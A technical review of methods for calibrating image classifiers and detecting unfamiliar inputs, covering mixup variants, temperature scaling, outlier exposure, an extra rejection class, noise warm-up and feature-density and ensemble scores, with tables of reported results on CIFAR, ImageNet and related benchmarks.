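| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 0.023 | 78.3% | 0.049 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 or 0.5 | 96.2% | 0.019 | 79.6% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0% | 0.100 | 79.5% | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing | 95.5% | 0.089 | 79.1% | 0.066 |

The smaller α, 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100, reduced the calibration error slightly, but an α of 1 made it much worse than ordinary training did. Thulasidasan and colleagues found the lowest calibration errors across their experiments with α between 0.2 and 0.4, close to the range of 0.1 to 0.4 in which Zhang and colleagues found the best accuracy. Overconfidence kept falling as α increased, so the higher error at 1 came from underconfidence. Thulasidasan and colleagues relate this underconfidence to manifold intrusion,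 though it also arises in the straight-line example above, which has no third class.

On ImageNet, mixup improved calibration for both ResNet-50 and the larger ResNeXt-101, but it calibrated better than label smoothing only on ResNeXt-101. Mixup was also about 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the other methods. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixup's calibration error did not rise even when training continued for 1,000 passes through the data. By then, ordinary training had reduced the training loss to almost zero, while mixup's loss remained well above zero.

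These gains depend largely on mixup's mixed labels, not just on the more varied images. Thulasidasan and colleagues tested this by blending the images but giving each blend the one-hot label of whichever source image had the larger weight, and the calibration benefit largely disappeared. This makes sense because one-hot labels again favour ever larger margins, and they switch abruptly from "cat" to "dog" at the midpoint.

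### Ordinary training with temperature scaling

Thulasidasan and colleagues left temperature scaling out of these calibration comparisons to measure the effect of training alone. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, argue that this is unfair to ordinary training, because anyone who needs reliable confidence can easily apply temperature scaling. They trained four sizes of ResNet on four image collections, with three values of α, and measured calibration before and after fitting a temperature.

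Before the correction, mixup had the lower ECE in nearly 60% of the comparisons. After it, mixup had the higher ECE in about 82%. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with the corrected figure second:

| Images | Ordinary training | Mixup, α = 0.1 | Mixup, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.027; 0.009 | 0.019; 0.010 | 0.137; 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.040; 0.008 | 0.022; 0.011 | 0.115; 0.009 |
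| CIFAR-100 | 0.125; 0.024 | 0.066; 0.019 | 0.074; 0.027 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.205; 0.012 | 0.075; 0.013 | 0.074; 0.017 |

A temperature below 1 can raise the confidence of an underconfident network, so temperature scaling removed most of mixup's calibration error too. After scaling, mixup's error was usually slightly larger than that of ordinary training. The main exception was CIFAR-100 with an α of 0.1, where mixup had the lower error for all four networks.

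These differences are small compared with some of the changes in accuracy. With an α of 1, mixup raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on CIFAR-100, but lowered it by 0.4 on house numbers and 0.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. Mixup might therefore still be the more useful choice for CIFAR-100, even if ordinary training with temperature scaling gives slightly better calibrated answers.

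A later comparison in *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gave more even results for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. After temperature scaling, mixup had a higher ECE than ordinary training in three of the six cases and a lower one in the other three.

### Shrunken labels and random changes

Wang and colleagues explain the corrected results using a theorem from *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) that splits mixup into two operations. The first moves every image and label part of the way towards the average of the whole training set. The second adds random changes that average to zero.

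With an α of 1, the larger of the two weights in a blend is 0.75 on average. If there are ten equally common classes, the average label is 0.1 for each. The first operation therefore changes the label of a cat photograph from 1 to

0.1 + 0.75 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.775

for "cat", and from 0 to 0.025 for every other class. If the photograph is then blended with a dog at a ratio of 75/25, the second operation lowers "cat" by 0.025 to 0.75, raises "dog" by 0.225 to 0.25 and reduces the other eight classes to zero. With other partners and ratios the changes are different, but they cancel out on average.

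Used alone, the first operation is a form of label smoothing. It would make 0.775 the best confidence for every training photograph, however easy or hard. Wang and colleagues argue that this reduces how much a later correction can help.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a two-class network is right about 99.9% of easy photographs and 80% of hard ones. If ordinary training gives them margins of 14 and 2.8, a temperature of 2 produces confidences of 0.999 and 0.80, which match the network's accuracy on each group. If mixup compresses the margins to 3.4 and 3.0, the temperature that gives the hard photographs 0.80 gives the easy ones only 0.83, so no single temperature can match confidence to accuracy for both groups.

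Wang and colleagues tested their explanation with four partial versions of mixup. The table shows the average change on CIFAR-100 relative to ordinary training, with all ECE figures taken after temperature scaling:

| Training | Change in ECE | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixup, α = 1 | +0.001 | +3.6 |
| Shrunken images and labels, no random changes | +0.022 | −3.9 |
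| Mixed labels, unmixed images | +0.016 | +1.5 |
| Blends within one class, one-hot labels | −0.007 | −1.1 |
| Blends across classes, one-hot labels | −0.005 | +0.2 |

The two versions with softened labels had the worst calibration, and the two with one-hot labels had the best. Thulasidasan and colleagues found little benefit from blending images without mixing the labels, but they measured calibration without a correction, when one-hot labels leave the network overconfident. Wang and colleagues measured it after temperature scaling, which can remove much of that overconfidence, so the two results need not conflict. Neither version with one-hot labels was as accurate as full mixup, so dropping the mixed labels is not a complete solution.

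### Recovering the original outputs

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose mixup inference in training (MIT), which blends the same two photographs twice, with different ratios, and uses the results to estimate the logits of the originals. The estimate assumes that logits change linearly with the blending ratio.

For example, suppose an 80/20 blend of a cat and a dog has a margin of +6, and a 20/80 blend has a margin of −6. If a is the margin of the cat photograph and b that of the dog photograph, then

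0.8a + 0.2b = 6
0.2a + 0.8b = −6

The solution is a = 10 and b = −10. The network then trains on these recovered outputs with the ordinary one-hot labels "cat" and "dog". If the two ratios are too similar, small errors in the blends' logits cause large errors in the estimates, so the best version keeps the ratios more than 0.5 apart. That version also separates the two images again at several layers of the network.

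On CIFAR-100, this version reduced the corrected ECE by 0.005 compared with ordinary training and raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, nearly as much as full mixup. It also raised average accuracy on the other three image collections. Wang and colleagues tried a similar procedure on networks already trained with mixup, blending each test image 15 times to recover its output. This also improved calibration, but was no better overall than averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks.

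However, MIT may lose the benefit of mixup for blended images. If the recovered margins are +10 and −10 and the logits change linearly, the 70/30 blend has a margin of 4 and a confidence of 0.98. Mixed labels would have trained the network to give it 0.70. Wang and colleagues measured calibration on unblended test images, so their results do not show how large this effect is.

*Logit Mixing Training for More Reliable and Accurate Prediction* (Bang, Baek and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches in a method called LogitMix, which adds two losses to the usual mixup loss. One trains on the original images with one-hot labels, and the other pulls a blended image's logits towards the same blend of the original images' logits. For the 70/30 blend above, the mixup loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85, while the logit loss is lowest at 4. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.087 and an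 accuracy of 78.3% with ordinary training, 0.040 and 79.8% with mixup, and 0.014 and 81.6% with LogitMix. When Bang and colleagues added the method to other ways of mixing images, the ECE sometimes rose.

In *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared MIT with mixup by training four types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and one on Tiny-ImageNet. MIT did worse, with a higher ECE than mixup in seven of the nine cases, and training with it took almost twice as long as ordinary training. The ECE figures appear to have been measured without temperature scaling, so they do not refute Wang and colleagues' claim about what happens after it.

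Ni and colleagues suggest using mixup only in the first stage of training. They then freeze the layers that compute image features and train a new final classifier on ordinary photographs, switching off a random subset of its weights in each pass. Averaged over several networks, this lowered mixup's ECE from 0.024 to 0.011 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.049 to 0.033 on CIFAR-100, with almost no change in accuracy. Like MIT, this method trains the final classifier without mixed labels, so it too could make confidence change less gradually across blends.

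### More realistic blends

Luo and colleagues attribute mixup's calibration problems partly to the blended images themselves. These look unlike any real photograph, so what a network learns about confidence from them may not carry over to real images. Luo and colleagues instead propose calibration-aware semantic mixing (CSM), which uses a diffusion model to generate an image from a mixture of two class labels. Starting each time from the same random noise, the model produces a series in which one animal gradually changes from a cat into a dog, as in the duck-rabbit series.

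The ratio given to the diffusion model is a poor label, because the animal may change abruptly partway through the series. Luo and colleagues therefore estimate a new label with CLIP. They compute the image's features and find their position on the line between the typical features of the two classes, where 0 is a typical dog and 1 is a typical cat. The new label for "cat" is then

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (position − 0.5)))

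where s is a number chosen on held-out images. It was 4 for CIFAR-10, so an image three quarters of the way towards the cat gets 0.73. The blends have a squared-error loss, which Luo and colleagues prove fits sharper and softer labels equally well when the network can barely tell the images apart. Cross-entropy would fit the sharper labels more closely.

On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 trained with CSM had an ECE of 0.013 without any correction. Ordinary training had 0.136 before temperature scaling and 0.029 after it, and mixup had 0.087 and 0.021. Further tests on CIFAR-100 help to separate the possible causes:

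| Training images and labels | Loss for the blends | ECE before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel blends, mixing ratio | Cross-entropy | 0.087 |
| Pixel blends, mixing ratio | Squared error | 0.025 |
| Generated blends, original ratio | Squared error | 0.052 |
| Generated blends, new label | Cross-entropy | 0.025 |
| Generated blends, new label | Squared error | 0.013 |

The generated images account for only part of the improvement. Plain pixel blends achieved most of the gain when the loss was changed, and generated blends did worse than pixel blends until they had the new labels. Those labels also contain information from CLIP, which was trained on far more images than the classifier.

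### Limiting sensitivity to small changes

*Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pixel blends but changes the training objective. Hu and colleagues use distributionally robust optimization, which prepares a network for the worst case among all datasets within a certain distance of the training data. That worst case is difficult to find, so they approximate it with a penalty on how quickly the loss changes when the pixels change slightly.

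They tested ResNets on ordinary CIFAR images and on versions with noise, blur and other distortions. The results for CIFAR-10 with an α of 1 were:

| Training | ECE, ordinary images | ECE, distorted images | Accuracy, distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.033 | 0.176 | 75.5% |
| Mixup | 0.140 | 0.124 | 79.3% |
| Mixup with the penalty | 0.075 | 0.073 | 80.8% |

The mixup network's calibration error on ordinary images must be mostly underconfidence. It classified about 95.6% of them correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.044 of its ECE of 0.140. The penalty roughly halved the calibration error, but the network trained without mixup was still better calibrated on these images. The mixup network was better calibrated on distorted images, and the penalty widened that advantage.

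The choice of α mattered here too. With an α of 0.2, plain mixup had an ECE of only 0.025 on ordinary images. The penalty reduced this to 0.011 but raised the error on distorted images from 0.101 to 0.110. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Choosing pairs by their margins

In *CalibrateMix*, Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2026) choose which images to blend. They mainly study semi-supervised learning, in which only a few training images have labels and the network's own confident predictions serve as labels for the rest. If these predictions are wrong, mixup carries the mistakes into the blended images.

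Their method tracks each image's margin, the logit of its assigned class minus the highest other logit, throughout training. Images with a high average margin count as easy, and the rest as hard. The method then blends easy labelled images with hard unlabelled ones, and hard labelled images with easy unlabelled ones, so at least one label in each pair is reliable. It chooses partners from the most dissimilar candidates, which is the opposite of the strategy for preventing manifold intrusion.

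CalibrateMix's advantage over random pairing varied. On CIFAR-100 with 25 labels per class, the FixMatch method had an ECE of 0.212. Adding random mixup lowered it to 0.148, and adding CalibrateMix instead lowered it to 0.127. Random pairing therefore provided most of the improvement, and its error rate was slightly lower than CalibrateMix's. On STL-10 with four labels per class, random mixup raised the ECE of the SoftMatch method from 0.132 to 0.217, while CalibrateMix lowered it to 0.124. Careful pairing thus seems most useful when the network's own labels are unreliable. With labels for all of CIFAR-100, CalibrateMix reduced the ECE from 0.068 to 0.047.

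### Confidence on blends and unfamiliar images

All these calibration results are for ordinary test photographs, except for Hu and colleagues' distorted images. A low ECE on ordinary photographs does not show that a network gives a 70/30 blend a confidence of 0.70. Bang and colleagues looked directly at the space between classes, but only in a toy problem with two classes of points arranged in spirals. Ordinary training produced an abrupt switch between the classes, while mixup produced a wide band with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. Mixup also lowered confidence on the training points.

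For unfamiliar images, Thulasidasan and colleagues trained VGG-16 on STL-10 and tested whether its confidence could separate STL-10 photographs from ImageNet photographs of other classes and from random noise. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Method | Unlisted classes | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary training with temperature scaling | 0.56 | 0.54 |

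Mixup helped a lot with noise but only slightly with real objects. The low scores for temperature scaling are surprising because AUROC depends only on how the images rank by confidence. Thulasidasan and colleagues explain the scores by saying that temperature scaling lowers confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images alike, but a general drop would not change the ranking. A fall from 0.81 to 0.56 suggests an extreme temperature or some other problem with that test.

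Luo and colleagues' results support this doubt. They used the entropy of the output to separate familiar from unfamiliar photographs:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Temperature scaling | Mixup | CSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.867 | 0.821 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.881 | 0.841 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.764 | 0.785 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.801 | 0.816 | 0.805 |

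Mixup was worse than ordinary training with temperature scaling at detecting objects outside the network's known classes for the CIFAR-10 network, and slightly better for the CIFAR-100 one. CSM was clearly the best of the three for CIFAR-10 but had little or no advantage over mixup for CIFAR-100. Training on blends therefore doesn't reliably help a network detect unfamiliar objects.

One reason may be that every blend lies between two training images, so the mixed labels don't directly teach the network how to treat images elsewhere. Thulasidasan and colleagues tested images outside this region by adding increasing amounts of a random pattern to STL-10 photographs. The ordinary network first lost confidence and then quickly regained it, although its accuracy eventually fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. The mixup network's confidence fell gradually, along with its accuracy, which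 was still about 25% at the largest change. Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to ReLU networks however they are trained, so mixup alone cannot rule out high confidence even farther from the training images.

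## Lowering confidence on unfamiliar images and telling them from ambiguous ones

Mixup trains a network on labeled blends of its training photographs, but it provides no target for unfamiliar images, such as static or a bicycle when the network has no bicycle class. Some methods add a target for these images, usually equal probability for every class or an extra class. Others leave the classifier unchanged and compute a second score that estimates how familiar the image is.

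### Why one confidence number is not enough

If a classifier's only classes are cat and dog, its best output is 0.5 for each, whether the image shows a bicycle or a blurred animal that could be either class. A sharper photograph would help only with the animal.

Having more classes makes it easier, in principle, to tell ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. With ten classes, the ideal confidence is 0.5 for a picture that fits two of them equally well and 0.1 for one that fits none. But networks often stay fairly confident on unfamiliar pictures, so an unfamiliar picture can easily get 0.5 too. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) note that the entropy of the softmax output for an unfamiliar image can be low, high or anything in between, and can differ between networks trained on the same data.

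A blend can be ambiguous or unfamiliar, depending on the training set. After mixup training, a new cat–dog blend is familiar, and an output of 0.5 for each class matches the label the network learned for such images. A network trained only on ordinary photographs may also give 0.5 for each class, but only because the unfamiliar blend happens to lie near its decision boundary.

### Training on outliers

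Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure in 2018. Each training step combines ordinary photographs, which keep their usual labels, with outliers, which are images that should belong to none of the classes. The target for an outlier is the same probability for each of the K classes, so its loss is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_K) ÷ K

The slope of this loss with respect to each logit is the class's probability minus 1/K. If a bicycle gets logits of 4, 2 and −1 for cat, dog and truck, the slopes are +0.54, −0.21 and −0.33. The next training step therefore tends to lower the cat logit and raise the other two. CEDA uses noise in a similar way, but outlier exposure can use photographs, which resemble the unfamiliar images a classifier is likely to be given.

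Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, used 300,000 random images as outliers. They measured the false positive rate, here the share of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold accepting 95% of familiar ones. For CIFAR-10 networks, the rate fell from 51% with standard training to 12% with outlier exposure. It fell only to 20% when they instead fine-tuned an already trained network for ten passes.

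A second network can also generate the outliers. Willette, Lee and Hwang (2021), in *Improving Uncertainty Calibration via Prior Augmented Data*, train a generator to produce examples that are varied and close to the training data, but on which the classifier is very confident. The classifier then learns to give these examples probabilities closer to each class's share of the training set. The strength of this penalty is

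1 − e^(−d² ÷ 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance to the nearest training example and ℓ is a chosen length. The penalty is zero at a training example, 0.39 at a distance of ℓ and 0.86 at 2ℓ, so the classifier can stay confident where it has data. Willette and colleagues report better calibration on distorted images.

Their generator averages the codes of neighbouring training examples, so, like mixup, it produces examples that lie between them. Mixup would treat an example halfway between a cat and a dog as ambiguous and label it 0.5 for each. This method treats it as unfamiliar and pulls the classifier's output towards equal probabilities for all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

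### An extra class that wins far from the data

Another option is to add a "none" class and train it on outliers. In an ordinary network, however, the logit of this class is a weighted sum of the last layer's features, like every other logit. As the input moves away from the training data, any class's logit can grow fastest, so the "none" class is not guaranteed to have the highest logit.

Rashid and colleagues' method, PreLoad, changes how the network computes the extra logit. It squares each feature g, multiplies it by a positive weight w and adds a constant b:

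extra logit = w₁g₁² + w₂g₂² + … + b

An original class's confidence can approach 1 only if its logit's lead over every other logit grows without limit, and the extra logit prevents this. If the features grow, the extra logit's squared terms eventually outgrow the original logits, which are weighted sums of the features. If the features stay bounded, so do the original logits, and the extra logit never falls below b because its other terms cannot be negative. For ReLU networks, Rashid and colleagues also prove that the extra class has the highest confidence far enough along almost every ray from the origin.

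An invented example with one feature shows how late this can happen. Suppose the feature equals the scale factor α, the cat logit is 0.5α, the dog logit is 0 and the extra logit is 0.01α² − 5:

| Scale factor (α) | Cat logit | Extra logit | Probability of "cat" | Probability of the extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | −4 | 0.993 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 10 | −1 | 0.9999 | 0.00002 |
| 50 | 25 | 20 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
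| 60 | 30 | 31 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 50 | 95 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

The extra class has the highest confidence only beyond a scale factor of about 58, and the confidence in "cat" is at least 0.99 for most of the range below that. The proof does not establish the scale factor at which the change happens, so performance on real images depends on training with outliers.

To test the guarantee, Rashid and colleagues filled images with random pixel values and multiplied them by 10,000. The false positive rate for CIFAR-10 was 100% with standard training and with outlier exposure, but 0% with PreLoad. An ordinary "none" class averaged 20% over five runs, with an error margin that suggests one run failed completely and the other four succeeded. The next table gives the average false positive rates on six sets of valid images, two of which were noise. DDU is Mukhoti and colleagues' method, which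 measures the density of training examples around an image's features:

| Trained on | Standard | DDU | Outlier exposure | "None" class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.9% | 47.7% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.6% | 35.1% | 31.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| House numbers | 23.7% | 8.0% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 38.0% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 66.0% | 60.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

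PreLoad did about as well as the ordinary "none" class. The squared features therefore helped mainly on the extreme inputs, while most of the benefit on valid images came from giving outliers their own class. DDU used no outliers in training, so the comparison favours the other three methods.

An extra class can also lower the probability assigned to familiar objects in poor photographs, because a blurred cat may resemble an outlier. When Rashid and colleagues distorted CIFAR-10 images, calibration worsened most with standard training, less with the ordinary "none" class, and least with outlier exposure.

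PreLoad's guarantee helps little with blends. If the features of a blend were a blend of the two photographs' features, its extra logit would be at most the same blend of their extra logits. For example, if the cat's features are 4 and 0 and the dog's are 0 and 4, the sum of squares is 16 for each photograph but 8 for the even blend. The original logits may fall as well, so the extra class can still have the highest logit, but the proof doesn't ensure it.

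### A warm-up on random noise

Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, change the network before it sees any photographs, instead of adding outliers to training. They argue that overconfidence begins with a network's initial random weights. Their untrained networks were already too confident when given noise, and favoured some classes over others.

The warm-up uses noise images the same size as CIFAR-10 pictures. Each pixel value comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each image gets a random class label. The images and labels change at every step, so the network has nothing to memorize. The average loss is lowest when the network gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. During the warm-up, the loss fell while accuracy stayed at chance. The networks also became less confident on CIFAR-10 photographs and house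 numbers, which they had not yet seen.

Ordinary training follows the warm-up. Cheon and Paik trained fully connected networks with two to six layers on 500 to 32,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The warm-up reduced the ECE at every depth and amount of data, most of all in deep networks trained on little data. In ten six-layer networks trained on 4,000 photographs, the gap between average confidence and accuracy was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.43), though a test on ten networks could easily miss a small gap. The warmed-up networks were also better calibrated than ordinary networks that had reached the same accuracy, so the improvement in calibration did not come only from higher accuracy.

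After training, the warmed-up networks had lower confidence on house numbers and separated them from CIFAR-10 photographs more reliably. This is a fairly easy test, since house numbers look quite different from animals and vehicles. Cheon and Paik acknowledge that their networks and tasks were small and simple.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in April 2026 as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*. According to *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability*, a press release from KAIST, the researchers' university, random starting weights may be a fundamental cause of overconfidence. They cannot be the only cause, because larger margins lower the loss on one-hot labels whatever the starting weights. After the warm-up, the classifier still has a single softmax output, so it has no separate signal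 for ambiguity.

### Scores computed beside the answer

A second score can provide that signal. The simplest detection score is the confidence itself, which researchers in this field call the maximum softmax probability:

score = the largest of p₁, p₂, …, p_K

The energy score uses the overall level of the logits z, which softmax ignores:

score = ln(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. The energy itself is minus this score, so familiar images should have low energy and a high score. Logits of 4, 2 and −1 give a score of 4.1, and logits of −6, −8 and −11 give −5.9, although the confidence is 0.876 in both cases. But the score can also be lower for ambiguous images. A clear digit with logits of 10 and 0 has a score of 10.0, while a digit halfway between two classes, with logits of 5 and 5, has a score of 5.7, as does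 an even blend with the same logits. Standard training also doesn't control the overall level of the logits, so a low score is only indirect evidence that an image is unfamiliar.

Other scores compare the features in a late layer with those of the training images. For a single feature, one can measure the distance from a class in standard deviations:

distance = |feature − class average| ÷ standard deviation

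The Mahalanobis distance extends this to many features and takes their correlations into account. Mukhoti and colleagues instead compute a density. They fit a bell-shaped distribution N to the features of each class, with its own average and covariance (the spread of the features and the correlations between them), and add the results:

density = sum over classes of (class share × N(features; class average, class covariance))

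Suppose a feature averages 6 for cats and 0 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If an even blend has a value of 3, it is three standard deviations from each class average, and the density there is about 2% of the density at either average. The blend therefore looks unfamiliar even though it lies halfway between two known classes. An ambiguous photograph could also look unfamiliar if the training set contained few like it.

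The density is useful only if unfamiliar images have unfamiliar features. A network can discard whatever makes a bicycle different and give it the features of a cat, a failure called feature collapse. To discourage this, Mukhoti and colleagues want distances between features to stay within fixed multiples of the distances between images:

lower limit × image distance ≤ feature distance ≤ upper limit × image distance

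Some classifiers use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so help preserve differences between images. They also use spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch those differences.

The last kind of score needs an ensemble, meaning several networks trained separately on the same data. If p̄ is the average of their predicted probabilities, their disagreement is

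disagreement = entropy of p̄ − average entropy of each network's output

This quantity is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of network. Two invented networks show how it differs from the entropy of the average:

| Picture | First network (cat, dog) | Second network (cat, dog) | Entropy of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
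| Unfamiliar, different answers | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Unfamiliar, same answer | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.06 | 0 |

Only the disagreement between the two networks, not the entropy of their average prediction, separates the first two pictures. Neither measure shows that the third picture is unfamiliar, because both networks make the same confident mistake.

Mukhoti and colleagues use this formula to show why a single network can be misleading. If two pictures have the same entropy of the average but the networks disagree more about one of them, at least one network must have a lower entropy for that picture than for the other. In the table, each network is undecided about the first picture and almost certain about the second, which is the unfamiliar one. Someone with only one of these networks would therefore conclude that the unfamiliar picture was safer to classify.

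The following table gives what one would expect from these formulas. It assumes that the training set contained ambiguous digits but no blends or noise:

| Score | Ambiguous digit | Even blend of two photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | About 0.5 | 0.5 at the boundary, but possibly much higher | Anything from an even guess to almost 1 |
| Energy score | Somewhat lower than for a clear digit | Often lower than for the original photographs | Low if the noise activates few features, otherwise high |
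| Feature density | High | Low, unless the features fall inside a class | Low, unless the features collapse |
| Ensemble disagreement | Close to zero | High only if the networks place their boundaries differently | High only if the networks give different answers |

Checking for disagreement between training runs would probably miss many blends. In Somepalli and colleagues' maps, two ResNet-18 runs chose different classes at only about one in six points on the planes between photographs.

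### Ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing

Most test collections contain few ambiguous images, so a score can do well on them without separating ambiguity from unfamiliarity. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore built Dirty-MNIST, which is half ordinary handwritten digits and half ambiguous ones. According to the supplement to *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2023), they made each ambiguous image by using a generative network to turn two digits into lists of numbers, mix the lists and turn the result back into an image. They then drew several labels for each image at random from the predicted probabilities of an ensemble of classifiers, which they also used to help filter out meaningless shapes.

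The team trained three types of network on 120,000 of these digits and tested whether two scores could separate other such digits from the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST. The table gives the AUROC:

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy was about equally limited in all three networks at telling clothing from ambiguous digits, because many pictures of clothing had the same entropy as ambiguous digits. Feature density separated the two sets almost perfectly in the ResNet but did worse than entropy in LeNet. The networks were about equally well calibrated on digits, with an ECE between 0.021 and 0.023, so their calibration could not be used to tell which of them could recognize clothing as unfamiliar.

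Density alone could not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones, since both were common in training. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore use two scores in sequence. If the density is low, they treat the picture as unfamiliar and ignore the softmax output. If the density is high, high softmax entropy means the picture is ambiguous and low entropy means it is clear. A blend counts as unfamiliar if its features fall outside the known classes. If they fall inside, the softmax output determines whether the blend counts as ambiguous or clear, so a 70/30 blend with a confidence of 0.98 would count as clear.

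To check that the scores measure what they should, the team trained networks on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST. With more training data, the density of the test digits rose because the digits had become more familiar, while their softmax entropy stayed about the same because they were no less ambiguous.

The distinction also matters when a network chooses which images people should label next. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and had the network choose more from a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing by softmax entropy favoured ambiguous digits, which taught the network little, and accuracy never rose much above 50%. Choosing by low density gave 70% accuracy with 240 labelled digits. The difference was smaller when the pool contained only ordinary digits. The network then needed 245 labels to reach 90% accuracy using entropy and 160 using density.

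Dirty-MNIST is a favourable test for feature density because the networks had trained on ambiguous digits made by the same process, and because clothing looks very different from digits. The results don't show whether density could separate a new kind of ambiguous image from an unfamiliar but similar object, such as a handwritten letter.

### Similar and very different classes

Researchers usually divide tests into "near" ones, with unfamiliar classes similar to the known ones, and "far" ones, with very different images. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains how OpenOOD, a widely used collection of tests, makes this division. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, because their objects are similar. For ImageNet, OpenOOD divides the sets by how hard their images are to detect, so the near sets are harder partly by definition.

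Mukhoti and colleagues compared the main scores on larger networks (Wide-ResNet-28-10), again using AUROC:

| Score | CIFAR-10 or house numbers | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 or house numbers | CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| Energy | 0.946 | 0.889 | 0.780 | 0.813 |
| Feature density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| Five networks, entropy of the average | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.795 | 0.830 |
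| Five networks, disagreement | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.770 | 0.828 |

In each column, the network was trained on the first collection. Feature density had the highest AUROC in three of the four tests and needed only one network. Energy was no better than softmax entropy overall. The entropy of the average did better than disagreement in all four tests, probably because these photographs include few ambiguous ones. For the CIFAR-100 network, house numbers were harder to detect than Tiny-ImageNet photographs with every score except density, although house numbers look less like the training images.

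Scores based on features are not always better. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that a Mahalanobis method with CIFAR-100 networks had an AUROC of 0.467 on near tests, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.665 on far ones.

Mukhoti and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from classes the networks were not trained to recognise. With a ResNet-50, the AUROC was 0.514 for softmax entropy, 0.624 for disagreement among three networks and 0.713 for feature density. Entropy did little better than chance partly because researchers had chosen photographs for ImageNet-O that a ResNet-50 classified confidently.

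A harder test comes from mistakes in ImageNet itself. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) starts with 2,597 validation photographs that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of ImageNet's thousand classes. Annotators compared each photograph with similar classes, using reverse image searches and descriptions from an AI model. They found that 655 showed a clear object outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Another 962 showed an object that belonged to one of the classes. The annotators could not agree on a label for the other 980 or found them too unclear.

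People can also confuse unfamiliar images with ambiguous ones. The earlier project had marked 474 of the photographs as belonging to no ImageNet class. The new annotators confirmed this for only 205 of them, found an object from an ImageNet class in 197, and called the other 72 ambiguous.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detection scores on eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. Even the best combination, DINOv3-7B (a very large network) with a version of the Mahalanobis distance, had a false positive rate of 64.4%. For ResNet-50, the lowest rate was 80.2%. On NINCO, an earlier set of hand-checked photographs, the EVA02-L classifier's lowest false positive rate was roughly 20%, 3.8 times lower than on the new set.

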